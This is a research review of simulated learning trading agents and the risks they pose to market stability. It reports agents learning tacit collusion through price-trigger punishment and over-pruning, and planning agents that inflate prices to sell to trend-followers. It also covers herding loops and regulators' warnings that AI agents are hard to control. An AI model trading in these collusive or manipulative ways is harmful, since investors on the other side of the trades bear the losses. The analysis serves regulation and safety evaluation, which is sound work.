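Dou and colleagues measure collusion by how far the average profit π has moved from the Nash profit toward the cartel profit:

Δ = (π − π_Nash) / (π_cartel − π_Nash)

With little noise (σᵤ = 0.1), Δ averaged about 0.75, but the agents earned only about 10% more than two competitors would, because even a perfect cartel of two earns just 12.5% more.

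A high Δ is also easy to reach in this experiment. The 15 order sizes available to the agents run from just below the cartel's order to just above the Nash order (121 to 171 when the asset is worth 2). Two agents choosing among them at random would reach a Δ of about 0.68. So a high Δ alone doesn't show that the agents learned to collude. Their reactions when the experimenters interfere are better evidence.

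### Punishment through the price

When there is little noise, the price reveals how much the speculators bought. In Green and Porter's 1984 theory, this is enough to support a price-trigger strategy, in which everyone trades cautiously until the price moves further than cautious trading would explain, and then everyone competes for a while. Dou and colleagues prove that rational speculators can sustain this strategy in their market only if noise is low and ξ is high enough.

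The agents know none of this theory. According to Dou and colleagues, they reach a similar pattern in four stages:

1. At first, all agents choose mostly at random. Large orders earn the most against such opponents, so their estimated values rise.
2. As exploration fades, both agents place large orders. The price now moves strongly with the asset's value, profits fall toward the Nash level, and the estimates for large orders drop.
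3. In states where the previous price moved only moderately, the estimates for large orders eventually fall below those for small ones. Both agents then place small orders there. This keeps the price moderate, so the same kind of state comes back and small orders look better and better.
4. In states where the previous price moved strongly, large orders remain the better choice. A large price move is therefore followed by aggressive trading, which works as a punishment.

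To test this, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected noise order to the market after training. When it was about 0.25% of a speculator's usual order, the agents didn't react on average. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, both agents traded aggressively in the next period, to about the same degree in all three cases, and less aggressively in the one after. A trigger should work this way, with no response below a threshold and a similar response to anything above it.

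They also forced one agent to place a larger order for a single period. That agent gained and the other lost. In the next period, both traded aggressively and lost money. The agent that had deviated was reacting to the price, as its rival was, and had no record of who had caused the move.

The strongest evidence is that Δ fell to zero when the agents could no longer observe the previous price, which means they learned to compete. Collusion also grew as the discount factor rose from 0.05 to 0.95, as expected if the threat of lower future profits deters the agents from competing.

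In a discussion of *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Hao Yang asks whether matching the theory means that the agents have "learned" its principles. Dou and colleagues themselves say that the agents recognise patterns and don't reason about punishment. They also found only an approximate equilibrium, in which no small change of strategy would raise an agent's profit. The investors on the other side of the trades are affected in much the same way whether or not the agents understand what they are doing.

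### Caution learned from bad luck

With σᵤ = 100, the noise trader's orders are nearly as large as a speculator's, and the price is a poor indicator of what the speculators did. When Dou and colleagues forced one agent to deviate in this market, that agent gained, the other lost, and neither changed its behaviour afterwards, so the deviation went unpunished. Average profits were still about the same as with low noise.

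Dou and colleagues explain this by over-pruning, in which agents discard aggressive orders after unlucky results. A simplified example shows how it works. Two agents can each trade cautiously or aggressively, with these average profits for the agent in the left column:

| | Other is cautious | Other is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is cautious | 62 | 52 |
| Agent is aggressive | 70 | 56 |

In this example, cautious orders always earn their average profit, while aggressive orders earn 90 more or 90 less than theirs, depending on what the noise trader does. The agents use a step size of 0.1, consider only immediate profit, and no longer explore. Both start with correct profit estimates for an aggressive opponent, 56 for aggressive orders and 52 for cautious ones, so both trade aggressively.

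If the noise trader buys at the same time as the agents, the price jumps and each agent earns 56 − 90 = −34. Its new estimate for aggressive orders is

0.9 × 56 + 0.1 × (−34) = 47.

That is below 52, so both agents switch to cautious orders. They now earn 62 each, and their estimates for cautious orders climb toward 62. The estimate for aggressive orders stays at 47 because neither agent places one again, although an aggressive order would now earn 70 against a cautious opponent.

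If the noise trader had sold instead, each agent would have earned 146 and raised its estimate to 65. It would have kept trading aggressively, and later results would have pulled the estimate back down. Two bad periods in a row would then have been enough to make it switch. An agent keeps using an action it overestimates, so it corrects the error, but an estimate that is too low can last forever because the agent stops using the action.

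An agent that does this alone only hurts itself. When both agents do it, each earns 62 instead of 56, so Dou and colleagues call it collusion through "artificial stupidity". They call the price-trigger version collusion through "artificial intelligence".

In the real experiment, cautious orders are also risky, about three quarters as risky as aggressive ones, so the bias builds up more slowly. It can build up because the step size never shrinks. With α = 0.01, an estimate keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation about 7% as large as that of a single profit. When the asset is worth 2 and σᵤ is 100, the estimate's standard deviation is about 2, but neighbouring order sizes differ in average profit by only about 0.4, so the agent can't reliably tell which is more profitable.

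Heavy noise seems to push agents toward caution, but the narrow range of orders accounts for much of their high profits. Averaged over all asset values, two competing speculators would earn about 49 each per period, two choosing orders at random 53, and two cartel members 55. The agents earned about 54 with σᵤ = 100, which is hard to distinguish from random choice in rounded figures. With σᵤ = 250 they earned 54.5, nearly as much as cartel members.

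Dou and colleagues also found over-pruning in a market with few information-insensitive investors (ξ = 5), even with low noise (σᵤ = 0.1). They attribute this to the market maker now prioritizing accurate prices. But in their pricing formula, the market maker's estimate of the asset's value still has a weight of only 0.4%. The speculators' orders did become about 100 times smaller, so noise of 0.1 disturbs this market about as much as noise of 10 disturbs the original one. The experiment may therefore be testing the effect of noise again more than the effect of a different kind of market.

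### What happens to prices

Speculators who hold back leave some of their information out of the price. If both always placed the same order, a Δ of 0.75 would put that order halfway between the Nash order and the cartel's. For an asset worth 2, the low-noise market would look like this:

| | Competition | Δ = 0.75 | Cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of each speculator | 167 | 146 | 125 |
| Price | 1.67 | 1.58 | 1.50 |
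| Mispricing | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Price informativeness (competition = 100) | 100 | 77 | 56 |

Mispricing is the gap between the average price and the value. Price informativeness is the variance of the speculators' total order divided by the variance of the noise trader's order. At a Δ of 0.75, the speculators' profits rise by about 9%, but mispricing rises by 25%. In the simulations, mispricing was also higher and prices were less informative when collusion was greater, whichever mechanism produced the collusion.

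Dou and colleagues also report lower liquidity, but this result is weaker than it sounds. Their measure is based on how much the market maker's position changes when the noise trader's order grows by one unit. In the main experiments, the other investors absorb nearly all of that increase, so the market maker's position changes by less than a millionth of a unit with or without collusion. The price impact of an order is also about 0.002 in both cases.

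The researchers also examined whose losses funded the speculators' profits. With low noise, the two speculators together earned about 108 per period, all of it from the information-insensitive investors. Competing speculators would have taken about 98 from these investors, so collusion cost the investors about 10 more. With σᵤ = 100, the information-insensitive investors lost 88 and noise traders lost 20.

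In the market with ξ = 500, the extra profit from collusion comes from the other investors, even when the market is very noisy. Noise traders lose the price impact times the variance of their orders, whether the speculators collude or compete. When the standard deviation of those orders, σᵤ, is 250, the loss is 125 (0.002 × 250²), and noise traders become the main source of total profits. Goldstein says in an interview, Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, that they become the main source of collusive profits in a very noisy market, but this holds only for total profits.

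### Dealers that learn their quotes

Unlike speculators, who compete through quantities, dealers compete through prices, which makes undercutting easier and, in theory, competition fiercer. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) had two Q-learning market makers quote prices to a million clients in turn. Each client wants to buy one share and values it at its true worth plus a random personal amount. The client buys from the cheaper market maker if the price is below that valuation, and the market makers split the sale if their prices are equal.

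The market makers don't know what the share is worth. Clients are more likely to buy when it is worth a lot, so the market makers sell more often when selling loses money. This problem is known as adverse selection. The competitive price, named after a 1985 model by Glosten and Milgrom, is just high enough to cover these losses.

Because these algorithms have no state, they have no access to past prices and cannot punish rivals. Colliard and colleagues say this design leaves no scope for tacit collusion. The market makers still usually settled on a shared price above the competitive one. HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive*, a summary by the same researchers, reports that the price was sometimes almost twice the competitive one.

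The cause resembles over-pruning. Suppose every client buys and the two market makers split the sales at a markup of two dollars. A market maker that slightly undercuts the other raises its average profit per client from one dollar to nearly two. At a markup of 20 cents, the gain is less than ten cents, but the share's value may still vary by several dollars from one client to the next. As the markup shrinks, an agent therefore needs more trials to learn that undercutting is more profitable, while its exploration is fading. Prices fall early in training but stop falling before they reach the competitive level.

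This explanation also fits the other results. Prices came closer to the competitive level when more market makers took part, because undercutting then wins a larger share of sales. Prices were further from that level when clients' valuations varied more, which makes profits noisier. Adverse selection raised prices but reduced their excess over the competitive price, because profits were less noisy than in otherwise identical markets without it.

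After training, the agents also reacted unevenly to changes in the cost of adverse selection. When this cost rose, their usual price became less profitable and they soon switched to a higher one. When it fell, their usual price became more profitable, so they had no reason to try a lower one.

Dou and colleagues found much the same mechanism as Colliard and colleagues, but only Dou and colleagues call it collusion. Under their definition, agents collude if they earn more than at the Nash benchmark and each could gain in the short run by deviating, at the others' expense. The definition does not require agents to punish deviations.

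| Case | Profits above the Nash benchmark | Deviating pays at first | Punishment | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dealers who fix a markup by phone and punish cuts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Price-trigger agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Over-pruning agents | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Colliard and colleagues' market makers | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Dou and colleagues acknowledge that over-pruning might not count as collusion as Calvano and colleagues use the term. In their 2020 study of learned prices in ordinary product markets, Calvano and colleagues found high prices sustained by punishment. It seems better to reserve "collusion" for such cases, because the distinction affects what a regulator should do. Agents that punish need information about their rivals' past actions, which a regulator might limit. Limiting it would not address over-pruning, because agents that have stopped learning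 too early don't depend on that information.

### Smaller price steps and other dealer experiments

A regulator might try to encourage undercutting by reducing the tick, the smallest price step. *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets* finds that learning market makers tacitly collude and that a large tick obstructs competition. In the paper, a smaller tick lowers costs for traders who accept the market makers' quotes, but it also slows the algorithms' convergence.

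Colliard and colleagues show that slow convergence can undo the benefit of a smaller tick. With more possible prices, the agents try each one less often before exploration fades, and a very small tick made spreads wider again in their experiments. The two results are compatible if the first describes where the agents end up given enough time and the second describes where they are when exploration fades. HEC Paris notes that US regulators have begun cutting the tick from a cent to half a cent for some stocks.

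In *Dynamics of market making algorithms in dealer markets*, Cont and Xiong (2023) used deep reinforcement learning instead of tables. Their dealers adjust their bid-ask spreads with only partial information about the market. Cont and Xiong represent competition by a Nash equilibrium and collusion by a Pareto optimum, an outcome in which no dealer can do better without another doing worse. They found that the learned spreads could stay above the competitive level even though the dealers shared no information. The dealers face inventory costs but no adverse selection, so such spreads don't seem to depend on one market model or on small tables.

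*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025) reports the opposite, "competition without collusion". One of its agents took business aggressively from another and narrowed the average spread. However, that agent competed in a zero-sum setting, gaining exactly what its rival lost, and two such agents can't both profit from competing less. The result therefore shows that the choice of reward can prevent collusion, but not that agents rewarded for their own profit will compete.

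### Long training, identical agents and better algorithms

Yang asks whether anyone would really train a trading agent for as long as Dou and colleagues did, and whether conditions would stay the same throughout. Their training runs took 20 million to 50 billion periods. At one period per second of the US trading day, that is about three to 8,500 years.

Dou and colleagues answer that firms train agents in simulators, which can run through many trading periods quickly. This is only a partial answer for price-trigger collusion, because the two agents in the experiment trained together and, as the previous section noted, coordination may not persist when agents from separate training runs meet.

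The objection applies less to over-pruning, since each agent could learn excessive caution in its own noisy simulator and bring it to the market. Shorter training could even worsen the problem. HEC Paris estimates that the market makers might need billions of trades to learn to compete properly, far more than the million they had, and that real markets change too quickly to provide that many.

The agents' similarity raises another doubt, because both use the same algorithm with the same settings in the main experiments. Dou and colleagues also tested agents with different step sizes, and they describe similarity as helpful to collusion but not necessary. In a real market, agents could be similar because they come from the same source. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues compare this to a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a shared supplier.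 Firms that buy their trading agents from one developer might fit that description, and their contracts would give a court something more concrete to examine than two price histories.

Similar agents are also a problem even when they don't punish each other. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that naive participants can together produce sensible market prices if their errors are independent, but agents trained on similar data may share their errors. Over-pruning is one such error, since it makes every agent too cautious.

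The most serious doubt about over-pruning is that a better learner would avoid it. In the high-noise market, when the asset is worth 2, an agent whose rival buys 125 earns 69.4 on average by buying 167 and 62.5 by buying 125. About 150 trials of each order would separate the two averages by two standard errors. An analyst could find this with a spreadsheet, and the firm could act on it because nobody in that market punishes deviations.

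Dou and colleagues reply that firms may prefer not to improve their algorithms. They added a second layer of learning to choose each agent's step size, where smaller steps give more accurate estimates. The agents often settled on larger, less accurate steps, even though one agent could have gained by improving if the other stayed the same. When one agent improves, the other's strategy becomes unprofitable, so it improves too, until neither earns much.

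Colliard and colleagues tested a similar idea by letting the market makers' owners choose the learning and exploration rates. An owner who chose more exploration profited for a while from undercutting the rival, but the rival eventually cut its price too, and both ended up worse off. Each owner therefore found the original settings best.

Both tests offer only different settings of the same basic method, so neither shows what would happen if a competitor arrived with a different method. The reply also turns the case into ordinary tacit collusion, in which a firm keeps a weak algorithm because it expects its rivals to retaliate against a stronger one. The people who made that decision can be asked about it.

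Tests so far give no reason to expect that stronger learners will stop colluding. When Dou and colleagues let their agents observe more of the past, price-trigger collusion became stronger. Punishment also appeared among the deep-learning execution agents in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, as described in the previous section. Later work by Dou and colleagues, discussed in the next section, extends the method to agents that plan ahead. All of this evidence comes from simulations. Goldstein (2026), in slides for a European Central Bank forum, says that limited data make it hard to study the question in real markets.

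The two mechanisms also need different remedies. Hiding past prices ended collusion in the low-noise market, but Dou and colleagues warn that limits on memory or complexity could make over-pruning worse. Colliard and colleagues' market makers set prices closer to the competitive level when they explored for longer. But the firm running the agent pays for that exploration, while much of the benefit goes to its clients.

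## Prices when many participants learn

The colluding agents in the previous section made prices less informative by trading less aggressively. Learning agents can also push a whole market up or down quickly without cooperating.

In herding, agents react alike to the same news or price move, so they all buy or all sell at once. In a loss of liquidity, market makers withdraw their offers together, so a sale of ordinary size moves the price much further than usual. In amplification, agents profit from a price move that they help to cause, for example by selling just before others they expect to sell. Amplification is the only one of the three in which agents gain from the price move, since a herding agent may well lose money on the fall it worsens, and a market maker withdraws to avoid a loss.

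### How a fall can feed itself

Suppose that whenever a share falls by 1%, the agents that hold it sell 50,000 shares, and that selling 100,000 shares lowers the price by 1%. Bad news lowers the price by 1%. The agents sell 50,000 shares, which lowers it by another 0.5%. They respond to that fall by selling 25,000 more, and so on. If each 1% fall causes a further fall of g percent, the total is

1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g)

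With g = 0.5 the price falls by 2% in total, and with g = 0.9 by 10%. If g is 1 or more, the selling never stops by itself. Herding raises g because more agents sell after each fall. A loss of liquidity raises it because each sale moves the price further, and amplification raises it because some agents sell when they expect others to sell.

Now suppose that market makers withdraw a fifth of their remaining offers after each round of selling:

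| Round of selling | Total fall with constant depth (%) | Total fall when market makers withdraw (%) |
|---|---|---|
| News only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.81 |
| 3 | 1.88 | 2.06 |
| 4 | 1.94 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 1.97 | 2.59 |
| 6 | 1.98 | 3.03 |
| 7 | 1.99 | 3.88 |

In both markets, the price changes by less each round over the first four rounds, so someone watching would probably think it was settling. In the market that is losing its offers, g passes 1 in the fifth round, and from then on each fall is larger than the last.

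### Herding that volatility does not reveal

Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, analyses a simple model of herding. The setting is an automated market maker, common in cryptocurrency trading, where a formula sets the price from the quantities in a shared pool. The return in each period is

rₜ = β × (sign of rₜ₋₁) + news

where the sign is +1 after a rise and −1 after a fall. If β is positive, most of the reacting traders are herd-followers, who buy after a rise and sell after a fall. If it is negative, most of them bet against the last move. The news is random, with a standard deviation of s.

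The price falls for an average of 6.3 periods in a row when β = s, but only 1.2 when β = −s. The returns in the two markets differ only in their order, so volatility and the number of falls of any given size are the same. Trading volume is also the same if the two groups of traders are equally large. In that case, a regulator who monitors only volatility and volume could not tell the market that worsens shocks from the one that absorbs them.

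The regulator could instead count how often a rise follows a rise or a fall follows a fall. Aldridge proves that 9(s/β)² × ln(1/δ) observations are enough to tell herding from its opposite with an error rate of at most δ. For an error rate of 5%, that means 27 observations if β = s, and about 2,700 if herding is a tenth as strong.

The figure of 6.3 periods counts falls of any size. If only falls larger than s count, and β is 0.8s, runs last 1.7 periods with herding and 1.04 with its opposite. There is also little evidence for the theory in real prices so far. In two years of hourly data on three cryptocurrencies, Aldridge found no statistically significant tendency for rises to follow rises. Falls of more than 2% did come in slightly longer runs than chance would produce, but this is probably because hours with large price moves, up or down, tend to cluster.

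### Three traders defined by their rewards

The hourly data come from an October 2026 experiment in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, in which Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues trained three kinds of agent that differ only in their rewards. Each agent decides every hour whether to be fully invested in a cryptocurrency, half invested or out of the market. The basic reward is the return after trading costs, divided by recent volatility, with a penalty for holding the cryptocurrency during a crash.

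| Agent | Change to the basic reward | Its own hourly losses of more than 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrageur | Penalties for volatility and frequent trading | Fairly frequent |
| Manipulator | Bonus for frequent trading, less weight on later rewards | Rarest, but in the longest runs |
| Herd-follower | Bonus for holding more after a rise and less after a fall | Most frequent, in the shortest runs |

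The arbitrageurs had the steadiest risk-adjusted returns, although those that traded also had the most volatile ones. Aldridge and colleagues conclude that regulators should target particular behaviours instead of limiting volatility or turnover for everyone.

The experiment can't support much of that conclusion, as the paper largely acknowledges in its limitations section. The recorded prices did not react to the agents, and each agent trained alone, so the "manipulator" could not influence prices or other agents. It was an agent with a bonus for trading often. The comparisons rest on one training run per configuration and on reading charts by eye. With one of the two learning algorithms, the arbitrageur learned to hold nothing in two of the three currencies.

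Aldridge's later paper partly explains why the herd-follower's runs of losses are short. An agent that sells half a full position after every fall has nothing left after two falls in a row, so it can't lose money in a third. The explanation is only partial because the proof covers an agent that follows the last period's move, whereas the trained agents mostly followed price changes over 4 and 24 hours. In a market that reacts to trades, the same sales would push the price down further for everyone else. A firm that looked only at its own agent's losses would not see that the agent's quick exit helped to prolong the fall.

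### Riding the herd

Would agents that seek only profit trade against the herd and steady the price? In Aldridge's model they do the opposite. Profit-seeking traders can ride the herd, by trading in the direction of the last move and closing the position one period later, or lean against it, or stay out. Riders gain the herd's price impact multiplied by the chance that a price move continues. In the main example, the herd's impact is 0.3, a round trip costs 0.2 in fees, and the standard deviation of the news is 1:

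| Share of traders who ride | Chance that a move continues | Rider's profit after fees | Average run of falls (periods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | −0.015 | 2.62 |
| Half | 70% | 0.011 | 3.36 |
| All | 72% | 0.016 | 3.59 |

Riding loses money when nobody else does it. But riders make price moves more likely to continue, so riding becomes profitable once more than about 21% of traders do it. In Aldridge's simulations of learning agents, the share of riders fell to about 1% when it started at 15%, and rose to 98% when it started at 40%. Two markets with identical traders and fees can therefore end up behaving quite differently because they started with different shares of riders.

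Trading against the herd always loses money in this model, whatever the fee. This result depends on the traders having no outside information about the asset's value. An arbitrageur who sees a higher price on another exchange has a good reason to buy after a fall, and Aldridge accepts that such traders could make the opposing trades that the model lacks.

### Agents that plan ahead

A rider waits for a price move, but an agent that plans ahead could start one. Suppose each purchase of 1,000 shares raises the price by ten cents, each sale of 1,000 lowers it by ten cents, and neither effect fades. Speculators buy first, investors who buy after rises follow, and the speculators then sell to them:

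| Step | Shares | Average price (dollars) | Price afterwards (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculators buy | 1,000 | 10.05 | 10.10 |
| Followers buy | 1,500 | 10.175 | 10.25 |
| Speculators sell | 1,000 | 10.20 | 10.15 |
| Followers sell | 1,500 | 10.075 | 10.00 |

The speculators make 150 dollars and the followers lose 150. Without followers, the speculators would have bought and sold at the same average price, because traders can't profit from a round trip through linear price impact alone.

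Dou, Goldstein and Ji, whose collusion experiments the previous section described, have studied whether learning agents discover this kind of scheme (Knowledge at Wharton, *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility*, October 2026). *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes their model market, which has a few informed speculators, investors who buy after rises and sell after falls, and arbitrageurs with limited ability to correct the price. The speculators are reinforcement learning agents with a planning module. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) explains that these agents can anticipate how the market will develop, while those in the earlier study only reacted to past outcomes.

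Dou points out two obstacles to such a scheme. First, the speculators have a reason to abandon the plan once the price is high. In the example, if two speculators hold 500 shares each when the price reaches 10.25, the first to sell gets an average of 10.225 and the other gets 10.175, so each wants to sell first. Second, if no large bubble forms, the speculators can hardly punish one who deviates.

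The agents coordinated anyway, without communicating, by learning a more elaborate version of the price-trigger strategy. When an asset's value rose, they bought together and drove the price well above the new value, then sold together until it came back down. They also did the reverse, driving prices too low. Prices became more volatile, and Goldstein described the reversals as "crash-like". The agents settled on this behaviour when trend-following was strong.

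How often this would happen in real markets therefore depends on how many investors chase price rises and how freely arbitrageurs can bet against them. Goldstein argues that experiments on AI agents are easier to apply to the real world than experiments on people, because the agents don't know whether they are in a laboratory. That removes one doubt, but the main one is that the simulated investors keep buying after price rises however much they have lost, while real investors might learn to stop or leave the market.

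An experiment with language models also links thinking ahead to bubbles. *Machine Spirits* (2026) reports that traders run by the model Qwen3-14B produced speculative bubbles in none of 40 simulated markets when their step-by-step reasoning was switched off, and in all 20 markets when it was on. Nothing else changed, but the comparison covers only one model. The markets without bubbles weren't rational either, because 90% of the agents in them made biased forecasts.

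### When market makers leave

Aldridge also adds market makers to the herding model. They earn a spread of 0.2 for each unit they take from the herd, but they lose money when the price keeps moving in the same direction. When there are no riders, the market makers shorten the average run of price falls from 2.62 periods to 2.00.

As riders bring in more capital, price moves last longer and market making becomes less profitable. In an example with a lower fee, which keeps riders always active, the market makers stay until the riders' capital reaches 0.51 (in units where each herd trade has a size of one and the herd's trades add up to 0.3). Then they all leave, and the average run of price falls jumps from 3.00 periods to 3.37. These longer runs make market making even less profitable, so a small drop in the riders' capital does not bring the market makers back. They return only after it falls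 below 0.21.

The market makers exit suddenly partly because the model assumes they all earn the same spread and face the same losses. Market makers with different costs would presumably leave at different points. Paying market makers more makes the exit less likely, and Aldridge recommends this over a uniform fee, which can drive out riders but gives no one a reason to trade against the herd.

### An order book full of learning agents

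Rosenzweig (2026), in *Agentic Limit Order Books*, filled a simulated order book with learning agents to see when the book would break down. Most are liquidity providers, which learn to profit from placing limit orders and can see a fixed number of ticks beyond the best prices. A smaller group, the scalpers, see only the best two price levels on each side. One other trader sends random market orders of up to 50 units.

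Rosenzweig varied the number of liquidity providers and how many ticks they could see, and ran each combination 10,000 times. The market behaved in one of three ways:

| Regime | When it occurs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | Fewer liquidity providers than a fixed minimum | One side of the book empties in over 90% of runs |
| Continuous | Enough liquidity providers, and they see far enough into the book | Trading continues and the price moves normally |
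| Frozen | Too many liquidity providers for the depth they can see | The mid-price moves by much less than a tick |

The minimum number of liquidity providers doesn't depend on how many ticks deep they can see, but the depth they need to keep the price from freezing grows in proportion to their number. If 10 providers need to see five ticks, for example, 20 need to see ten. If they see less than that, they crowd into the same few price levels, and the long queues hold the price in place.

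The minimum number of liquidity providers is enough only if the random market orders favour neither buying nor selling. Rosenzweig explains that if the orders lean strongly to one side, they will eventually use up the capacity of any fixed number of liquidity providers, and the order book will collapse. Herding produces this one-sided flow, so having enough liquidity providers for normal trading doesn't protect a market against it.

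To measure price impact, Rosenzweig inserted a single order to buy 200 units, four times the size of the largest ordinary market order, and compared the resulting prices with those in runs without the order. In the continuous regime, the impact faded when volatility was below about 4.21 ticks, lasted when it was about 4.21, and grew when it was higher, as one purchase set off a cascade of price rises. In the frozen regime, the order dislodged the price in only a few runs when volatility was below about 0.1 ticks, but in most runs when volatility was higher.

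The threshold of 4.21 ticks is specific to this simulation and order size, so it can't be taken as a danger level for real markets. The measure could also make a lasting impact appear to fade, because Rosenzweig divides the average price difference by how much prices vary between runs, and that variation normally grows over time.

Rosenzweig acknowledges that using identical agents within each group is "clearly unrealistic" as a model of live trading. This simplification made it possible to map the regimes with just two numbers, but identical agents are also the most likely to fill up or freeze together. The study doesn't compare them with agents that follow fixed rules, so it can't show how much of this behaviour comes from learning.

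### What the Bank of England expects

Central banks, most prominently the Bank of England, have raised the same worries. Jonathan Hall is an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the financial system. In a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep*, he described two imaginary trading algorithms.

"Val" trades on what assets are worth and does this better than people, so it attracts their capital and they leave the market. Prices become more accurate in normal times, but more money depends on similar models, which may all be wrong in a new situation. As money crowds into one strategy, its returns shrink, and traders have to borrow more to maintain them. Hall compared this to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel laureates among its founders that nearly collapsed in 1998.

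"Flo" predicts what other traders will do. It could learn that it makes the most money in unstable markets and start making shocks worse. Its behaviour on a normal day might not reveal this. Val illustrates herding, while Flo illustrates amplification. The Wharton agents that plan ahead are the closest existing example of an agent like Flo.

Hall said these were possible future risks and that nothing like them was visible in markets at the time. Les Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* reports that Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets but would keep watching for herding.

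The Bank's tone became more urgent in 2026. In April, it rejected the committee's charge that it was waiting to see what happened and said it was preparing simulations of herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*. In June, Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden argued in a speech, *Agents of change*, that AI capabilities seemed to be advancing faster and that central banks should expect more surprises. Her main fear, according to The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026), is that agents all respond the same way to the same signal, even if each behaves sensibly.

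Now Finance (2026) reports that the Bank is testing this with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank. The researchers want to know whether AI agents herd and whether emergency trading halts would help. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) describes Project Logos, a related project with the Bank for International Settlements in which AI agents manage portfolios in simulated markets.

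In November 2026, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, individually and in groups. But its summary links those incidents to cyber and operational risks, so they aren't evidence that trading agents have destabilised prices.

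Business Quarter reports that the Financial Policy Committee still sees only limited use of AI agents in the most important financial functions. Of the financial firms that fully answered an October survey, 46% used agents that can act within set restrictions, 22% used agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. The survey covers every kind of financial business, so it doesn't show how many of these agents trade.

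Hall's 2025 statement describes the present, so it is compatible with the later warnings about a future with many more autonomous agents. Markets can also suffer from herding without AI. The same *Financial Stability Report* notes that hedge funds with similar strategies and a lot of borrowed money helped push up French government bond yields in 2026 by reducing their positions.

### The case for steadier prices

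AI agents might also make markets calmer. According to the PYMNTS article *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*, a Bank of England policy paper acknowledges that better risk management and more personalised investment strategies could reduce herding. Hall allowed that agents with different data and time horizons could be as varied as human traders, and thought AI might well increase variety at first. Hall expected variety to shrink later, because once firms agree on the best kind of model, nobody has much reason to fund a different one, but described this expectation as an intuition.

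Variety among agents weakens the loop at the start of this section if some agents buy while others sell. If value traders buy 30,000 shares for every 1% fall while the others sell 50,000, g drops from 0.5 to 0.2 and the total fall shrinks from 2% to 1.25%. Differences in software alone don't have this effect. Two agents from different developers will still sell together if both must sell after a 5% loss.

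Better-informed traders could help as well. In *The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability*, Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin (2026) trained several market makers in a simulated market where some other traders know the asset's true value. Informed traders usually cost market makers money through adverse selection, but their trades also move the price toward the true value, which makes the market makers' next quotes more accurate.

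Suppose the price is so low that informed traders buy twice as often as usual and sell half as often. If 10% of traders are informed, the market receives about 1.16 purchases per sale, which is weak evidence that the price is wrong. If 80% are informed, it receives three purchases per sale, and the price corrects quickly. In the simulations, informed trading hurt market makers most when few traders were informed. As the informed share grew, market makers' profits tended to rise, though unevenly. More profitable market makers have less reason to withdraw, but Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin did not test whether prices became more stable in a crisis.

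The most direct evidence that learning can steady prices comes from *Once Burned, Twice Shy* (2023), which trained agents on different proportions of market bubbles. The more bubbles an agent had seen in training, the better it suppressed later ones. This suggests that developers can reduce the danger through their choice of training data. However, the bubbles were artificial, and a rule ended them at a set time. Real bubbles have no scheduled end, so an agent that bets against one too early can lose a great deal.

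Having different kinds of traders doesn't guarantee stable prices either. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), which discusses agents that trade in electricity markets, argues that a mix of fast trend-followers and slower value traders can produce a series of bubbles. The speed of each group matters as much as its size. In the loop with constant depth, if value traders act only after the third round of selling, the price has already fallen by 1.88%, compared with 2% if they hadn't acted at all.

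## What it would take to call a trading policy safe to deploy

Suppose a firm has trained a market-making agent and wants to connect it to a real exchange. To call the policy safe to deploy, the firm needs five premises:

1. In tests, the policy's losses, positions and orders stay within limits that the firm set beforehand.
2. The tests resemble the live market, and the software in the tests is the software that will trade.
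3. The policy does not break rules of conduct, such as the ban on spoofing.
4. The results stay acceptable when other learning agents trade in the same market.
5. If any of the first four premises turns out to be wrong, limits outside the policy contain the damage.

The conclusion holds only for one version of the policy, in one market, at one order size.

The first four premises will never be certain. If the firm is 90% sure of each and the doubts are unrelated, it can be only 66% sure of all four, so there is about a one in three chance that it will have to rely on the fifth. In practice the doubts are related, because a crash can take the policy outside its tested conditions, make other agents sell at the same moment and make the firm's own position hard to close. The outside limits therefore have to work even when several of the other premises fail together.

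### Who can supply the evidence

| Premise | Evidence that would support it | Who could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Stays within limits in tests | Results for the exact version the firm will release, on its worst days as well as on average | The firm |
| Tests resemble the live market | Predictions for small live trades, written down first and checked afterwards | The firm, with its broker or exchange |
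| Obeys conduct rules | Tests that measure the losses of simulated traders who read the order book | The firm in its simulator; exchanges and regulators in the live market |
| Acceptable beside other learners | Tests against policies that other firms trained | An exchange, regulator or central bank |
| Outside limits contain the rest | Drills in which staff set off each limit on purpose and time how long trading takes to stop | The firm, with an auditor or investor checking |

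The firm should choose its limits before it sees the test results. Otherwise it can choose limits the policy already meets. It should also test the exact version it will deploy, because training the same agent again can give very different results, as in the cryptocurrency study described earlier. An average over many runs describes the training method better than it describes the agent the firm deploys.

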